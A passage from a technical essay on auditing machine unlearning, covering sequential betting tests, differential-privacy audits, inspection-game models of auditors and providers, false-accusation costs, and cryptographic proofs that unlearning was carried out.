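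Her false rejection rate is at most 5%, no matter when she stops. Suppose she quits as soon as she reaches 20 pounds. Since no bet favours her under the null, her average wealth when she quits can't exceed one pound. If she reached 20 pounds more than 5% of the time, the average would be above one pound. This result is called Ville's inequality.

The likelihood ratio gives such a bet for the publisher's quiz. Each right answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.6 and each wrong one by 0.4. For a model that guesses, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. Seven right answers in a row would take her from 1 pound to 26.8, and she could refuse the claim immediately. If the model is right 80% of the time, she reaches 20 pounds after 16 to 18 questions on average.

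The auditor also needs a rule for stopping when the model has forgotten, or an honest provider will wait forever. If she certifies once her wealth falls to a twentieth of a pound, the test becomes Wald's sequential test. Both error rates are then at most 5%, and the test needs at most 18 questions on average, whichever hypothesis is true, compared with 28 for the fixed test.

A bet designed for a model that is right 80% of the time shrinks the auditor's wealth in the long run if the model is right only 60% of the time, since six right answers and four wrong ones multiply her wealth by 0.43. She would therefore usually certify this model even though it still has a trace. With multipliers of 1.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one, she would detect the trace after about 150 questions. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that the bet with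 the fastest expected growth reproduces Wald's test when both hypotheses are fully specified. When the alternative is unknown, the auditor can use earlier results to adjust each bet, provided she fixes it before seeing the next result.

For certified unlearning, sequential testing roughly halves the number of models needed. In the most revealing case at ε = 0.1, the auditor can count marked and unmarked models and stop when one kind leads by 30. This gives error rates of 4.7% each and takes about 540 models on average, instead of 1,080. She can't do much better, because the lower limit of 530 models also applies to the average length of a sequential test.

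### Sequential audits of differential privacy

Larger savings are possible when nobody knows how strong the violation is. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, built a betting test for algorithms that claim to be differentially private. At each step, the auditor runs the algorithm once on each of two datasets that differ by one record. She multiplies her wealth by

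1 + λ × [f(first output) − f(second output) − τ]

Here f is a function that separates the two kinds of output, λ is the size of the bet, and τ is the largest average difference that the claimed ε and δ permit. The test updates f and λ from earlier outputs as it runs.

The researchers ran the sequential test on four faulty algorithms for computing an average, each with a claimed ε of 0.01. The test detected three of them in all 20 repetitions, after an average of 192 to 331 samples, and the fourth in 85% of repetitions, after about 1,140. It never rejected either of the two correct algorithms. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had missed two of the four faulty algorithms even with 500,000 samples.

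Early stopping explains only part of the improvement. González and colleagues also proved a tighter limit τ, which would help a fixed-size test as well. And each sample was one noisy average, which takes almost no time to compute. In a more relevant experiment, they audited individual steps of a training run that added too little noise, and rejected a claim of ε = 0.01 per step after about 60 observations, well before training had finished. To do this, they needed access to the gradients and had to insert an artificial gradient into the training.

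The method is weak for large ε because τ approaches the greatest difference the test can measure. For a mechanism with a true ε of about 3, the estimated lower bound rose very slowly. Kutta and colleagues test the whole trade-off curve instead. In settings with small ε, they needed about 10% to 25% of the samples that González and colleagues reported. They warn against reading this as a general ranking, since the two tests check different guarantees.

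No published audit of unlearning seems to have used e-values or any other sequential test. Sarmasarkar and colleagues fix the number of runs in advance, at 10, 100 or 500. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* uses fixed groups of 500 models, although Ribero, one of its authors, also co-wrote the sequential audit of differential privacy. The lack of sequential tests is surprising because early stopping is most useful when each observation requires a training run.

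Auditors of commercial language models already use such tests to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the service secretly answered 30% of queries with another model. A betting test needed about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model family, and about 68 when it was a different model. When the substitute was nearly identical, the test hardly ever reached a verdict within 200 queries. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) measured how many more queries a test needs when the alternative is unknown. Bets designed in advance for a particular substitute detected the substitution after 23 to 50 queries, while bets learned during the audit took 36 to 218.

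Unlearning auditors could also set their null the way *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) does. The paper tests whether companies that resell access to a language model deliver as much reasoning as the customer paid for. Its null is that the company cheats, so the 5% limit applies to certifying a company that cheats. If the evidence hasn't reached the threshold after three times as many request pairs as an honest company is expected to need, the verdict is "not certified".

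In the publisher's audit, the corresponding null is that the model gets at least 60% of the questions right. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 1.25 and each right one by 0.83. A model that only guesses is certified after about 150 questions on average. If the evidence builds slowly, the provider can pay for more questions without raising the risk of a false certificate. But the auditor can't start again with a fresh pound after a losing run, because that would be a second test.

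The auditor may multiply e-values only if each bet is still fair given all the earlier results. She can average e-values from overlapping tests of one model, because the average is a valid e-value however the tests are related.

### Numbers for each kind of test

| Test | Unit of observation | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, guessing against 80% right, both errors at most 5% | Question to one model | 28, or at most 18 on average with early stopping |
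| Quiz, guessing against 60% right, both errors about 5% | Question to one model | About 270 |
| Planted backdoor from Sommer and colleagues, 10% hits against 80%, both errors below 1.5% | Query to one model | 10 |
| Rank test with 4 forgotten facts and 20 candidates | Never-learned fact | At least 8 |
| Average accuracy on the forgotten class after UNSIR, to within 1 point | Independently trained model | About 184, with 3 unlearning runs each |
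| Certified algorithm with ε = 1 against retraining, both errors at 5% | Independently trained model | At least 6 |
| Certified algorithm with ε = 0.1 against retraining, both errors at 5% | Independently trained model | At least about 530 |
| Leak rate below 1%, at 95% confidence | Independent run of training and unlearning | 299, all clean |
| Leak rate below 0.1%, at 95% confidence | Independent run of training and unlearning | 2,995, all clean |

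## Audits of a provider who expects them

The sample sizes so far depend on the auditor knowing what failure looks like, such as a model that answers 80% of the publisher's questions correctly. But a provider that expects an audit can unlearn just enough to be likely to pass. If it knows that the auditor refuses at 15 or more right answers out of 20, it can stop unlearning once the model's accuracy has fallen to 55%. The auditor would catch that model only 5.5% of the time, although her test has 80% power against the failure she designed it for.

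A provider who expects an audit picks the alternative hypothesis, so the auditor can count only on her test's power against the provider's best choice. High power against one kind of failure is little evidence of power against another. The 2025 survey by Xue and colleagues cites several studies showing that dishonest providers can pass existing tests while keeping the data's influence on the model.

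Game theorists have worked on this problem since the arms-control talks of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as an extended hypothesis test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

### A game of unlearning and inspection

Lin and colleagues built a game of this kind for unlearning. The provider chooses ε, where zero means a perfect match with retraining and infinity means ignoring the request. The auditor, who can't see ε, chooses the number of inspections, m, and pays c for each. Under a *zero-tolerance* rule, if any inspection fails, the provider pays a fine p and has to unlearn again to a required level, ε₀.

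Unlearning more thoroughly lowers the risk of a fine but also makes the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues set this loss at A ÷ ε, with A = Gη², where η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G depends on the model. Apart from a constant, the provider's expected payoff is

e^(−mε) × (p + A ÷ ε₀ − A ÷ ε)

The first factor is the chance of passing the audit, and the second is what the provider saves by passing.

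The chance of passing comes from one of the error inequalities of certified unlearning, which puts the missed-detection rate of one inspection at no less than (1 − δ − false-alarm rate) × e^(−ε). Lin and colleagues assume that the auditor achieves this minimum, and for most of their analysis they set the bracket to one. If the inspections are independent, she misses the violation every time with probability e^(−mε), so

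detection = 1 − e^(−mε)

On average, the auditor collects p × (1 − e^(−mε)) in fines and spends mc. A small increase in m raises the expected fines at a rate of pε × e^(−mε) per inspection, which shrinks as m grows. She should add inspections until that rate has fallen to c:

pε × e^(−mε) = c, so m = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(pε ÷ c)

If pε is no larger than c, even the first inspection costs more than it brings in, and she does none. Otherwise, her detection probability at the best m is 1 − c ÷ (pε). With a fine 100 times the cost of an inspection:

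| Provider's ε | Inspections | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 90% |
| 0.027 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.01 | none | 0% |

A fractional number of inspections means the auditor varies the number at random around that average. She inspects most at ε = 0.027. At higher ε, violations are easier to detect, so she needs fewer inspections. At lower ε, she finds so little per inspection that the fines barely cover the cost.

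The auditor's payoff also includes a penalty for a high ε, to represent the public interest in forgetting. But in an unannounced audit the provider chooses ε without seeing m, so her choice of m can't influence ε, and the penalty doesn't affect that choice. At ε = 0.01 inspecting would lose money, so she doesn't inspect, even if the remaining trace is harmful.

In the game, a provider also risks a fine at any ε above zero. Lin and colleagues set ε₀, the level a provider must reach after failing an audit, at 0.1 in their simulations. According to the table, a provider already at exactly that level would be fined 90% of the time. Before using the model, a regulator would have to change the inspections to test whether ε is above ε₀.

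### Why inspections may fall as deletion requests rise

In equilibrium, the provider's ε is its best reply to m, and m is the auditor's best reply to ε. Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one such pair. They calibrated G to 2,000 on a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training images. With an inspection cost of 1 and a fine of 20, their equations have these solutions:

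| Share of training data to delete | Provider's ε | Inspections | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.060 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 0.136 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.175 | 7.2 | 71% |

When a provider has to delete more data, unlearning reduces its model's accuracy more, so the provider unlearns less thoroughly. At first, the auditor inspects more because there is more to find. Once deletion requests pass 4.6%, violations are so easy to detect that she can inspect less and still catch more of them. Lin and colleagues call this the "unlearning audit paradox". It occurs only when the fine is high, since with a low fine the auditor always inspects more as requests rise.

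The paradox is correct within the model, but its effect here is a fifth of an inspection. With a fine of 30, the number of inspections falls from 11.0 to 9.8 as the share of data to be deleted rises from 3.5% to 25%. Changes this small seem a weak basis for policy.

Lin and colleagues also find the pattern in real regulation. They describe the EU as having milder fines, fewer deletion requests and more audits, and China as having steeper fines, probably many requests, and new rules in 2025 that require less frequent audits. They present the model as one plausible explanation, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the two jurisdictions differ in many other ways.

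### Announced audits

Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor's payoff is higher if she announces the number of inspections before the provider unlearns than if she doesn't. It can't be lower, because she could announce the number from the unannounced equilibrium, and the provider would reply with the same ε. Avenhaus and colleagues call this *inspector leadership*. The inspector gains by committing to a strategy because she can then take the other side's reply into account.

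A higher payoff for the auditor doesn't have to mean better forgetting. With the same calibration, 2% of the data to delete and a fine of 20, the two kinds of audit compare as follows:

| | Inspections | Provider's ε | Detection | Fines minus inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | 6.2 | 0.084 | 40% | 1.9 |
| Announced | 2.7 | 0.118 | 27% | 2.8 |

The announcement cuts the auditor's inspections by more than half and raises her net revenue by nearly half. But it also raises the provider's ε from 0.084 to 0.118, slightly above the required maximum of 0.1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that announced audits can weaken unlearning when the auditor gives enough weight to revenue. Their simulations weight revenue and ε equally, but on this scale the rise in ε counts for only about 3% of the cost of one inspection.

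An auditor who cared more about forgetting could commit in advance to more inspections than she would otherwise carry out, and the provider would unlearn more thoroughly. Announcing the number of inspections therefore seems sound, but whether to announce fewer depends on what the auditor values. The argument does not extend to announcing the questions, which would help the provider unlearn only what they test.

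### A detection rate no test can reach

The formula for detection is the weakest part of the game. Lin and colleagues use only one of the two error inequalities. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the other is tighter when ε is below 2.9, and their simulations use values of ε well below that. At ε = 0.1, for example, a single inspection can catch at most 5.5% of violations, compared with the 14% they assume.

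Setting the bracket to one makes the problem worse, because it implies a δ of zero and no false alarms. The second inequality then puts missed detection at 100%, so the formula 1 − e^(−mε) describes a test that can't exist. Lin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold for other values of the bracket, but those calculations still use only one inequality.

The formula also needs independent inspections, which means that the provider has to repeat training and unlearning for each one.

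### Putting a price on false accusation

Neither side's payoff includes the harm of accusing a provider that complied. Older work on inspections gives this error more weight. In *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation together determine the inspector's equilibrium test, and *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both players want to avoid false alarms.

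Under zero tolerance, where a single rejection fails the provider, false accusations are common. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a provider that retrained from scratch would fail 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). With the 23 inspections in the first table, it would fail 69% of the time. A provider with ε = 0.1 would fail those 23 inspections at most 73% of the time, so the verdict barely distinguishes the two providers.

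This also weakens the incentive to comply. A fine deters a provider only if violating the rules makes the fine more likely. With ten inspections, choosing ε = 0.1 instead of retraining raises the chance of a fine by at most 3.3 percentage points, from 40.1% to 43.4%. The game's formula gives an increase of 63 points. More inspections can weaken the incentive further, because with 100 nearly every provider fails and the difference shrinks to about 0.3 points.

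Suppose a false accusation costs f, a correct one is worth p, and a share s of providers match retraining exactly. If the audit tests one model and has a false-alarm rate of α, it can detect at most e^ε × α of the violations (with δ = 0). Before inspection costs, its expected value is therefore no more than

α × [(1 − s) × p × e^ε − s × f]

If the bracket is negative, no test of a single model is worth running, however cheap it is. With ε = 0.1 and half of providers compliant, the bracket is negative when the harm from a false accusation is more than 1.1 times the benefit of a correct one. If 80% are compliant, that threshold falls to 0.28 times. An auditor who took this harm into account would ignore small violations and look for large ones, where the evidence can be strong enough to justify an accusation.

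She would also replace zero tolerance with a count of failures over many fresh runs. If she tests 50 independent runs at the 5% level and accuses the provider at six or more failures, she would accuse a provider that retrained 3.8% of the time and one with ε = 1 up to 69% of the time. Under zero tolerance, the same runs would lead her to accuse 92% of providers that retrained. Counting failures is better than a Bonferroni correction, which for ten inspections means testing each at 0.5%. A provider with ε = 0.1 would then have at most a 5.5% chance of failing any of them.

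### Proving that the unlearning was run

The auditor could instead ask for proof that the provider ran the unlearning procedure. This fits the conclusion of Thudi and colleagues that a provider's only auditable claim is to have used a particular algorithm. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, turned the idea into a protocol:

1. The provider publishes *hashes* of its training data and model. A hash is a short fingerprint, and finding other data with the same one is practically impossible.
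2. It trains the model and publishes a proof that this model came from those data by the agreed procedure.
3. When a user requests deletion, the provider runs the agreed unlearning procedure, adds the record's hash to a permanent list of deleted records, and proves that it did both correctly.
4. The user receives a proof that the record is on the list. Every later update needs a proof that no listed record has returned to the training data.

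The proofs are *SNARKs*, cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. Users can check them without seeing the data or the model. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a provider that followed the protocol practically always passes, and one that didn't has a negligible chance of forging a proof. Both error rates are therefore close to zero, but only for the claim that the provider ran the procedure on the stated records.

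Such proofs take a long time to compute. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a linear regression on 100 records with ten features each and then deleted ten records. Proving the deletion took five minutes when they retrained the model and 53 seconds when they used a form of gradient ascent. For a neural network with only four hidden neurons, the proof of the original training took 24 minutes.

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, consider proofs of full retraining impractical and prove a much simpler update instead. The roles are reversed in their setting, where a company asks its customers' devices to remove data from models each customer has personalised. The company specifies which weights to set to zero, and the device applies a prescribed correction to the others to restore the model's accuracy on the customer's own data. Proving that the device had done this took about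 two hours for a vision transformer, a type of image model.

Trusted hardware is another option. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) runs the computation inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory, and the hardware signs a statement of which code ran there. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also point out two difficulties, the enclave's limited memory and computation on graphics cards.

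A proof that the provider ran an unlearning procedure doesn't show that it works. The protocol accepts any unlearning method the parties agree on, including gradient ascent with no bound on how much of the deleted data's influence remains. A certificate shows that the algorithm works, but not that the provider ran it. Together they would cover both points, as long as the proof includes the random noise that the certificate relies on.

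Eisenhofer and colleagues identify a record by its user as well as its content, so their guarantee doesn't rule out the same content under another identifier. They leave this problem open because two honest users may well have the same data. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proofs of computation are also insufficient if the provider controls the random choices in training or if near-copies of the deleted record remain. It proposes random choices that outsiders can verify and a check that flags records with suspiciously similar effects on the model.

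Such proofs would prevent the provider from choosing ε in secret, because the agreed procedure would fix its value. The auditor could test that procedure once, over many runs and before any deletion request, instead of trying to catch each provider afterwards.

She would still have to check that customers are using the model that the proof covers. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and other researchers have developed proofs of individual answers to address it. Checking it with queries alone would be hard, because a model that has unlearned a few records may be nearly identical to the original, and the betting tests of commercial language models rarely detected such close substitutes.
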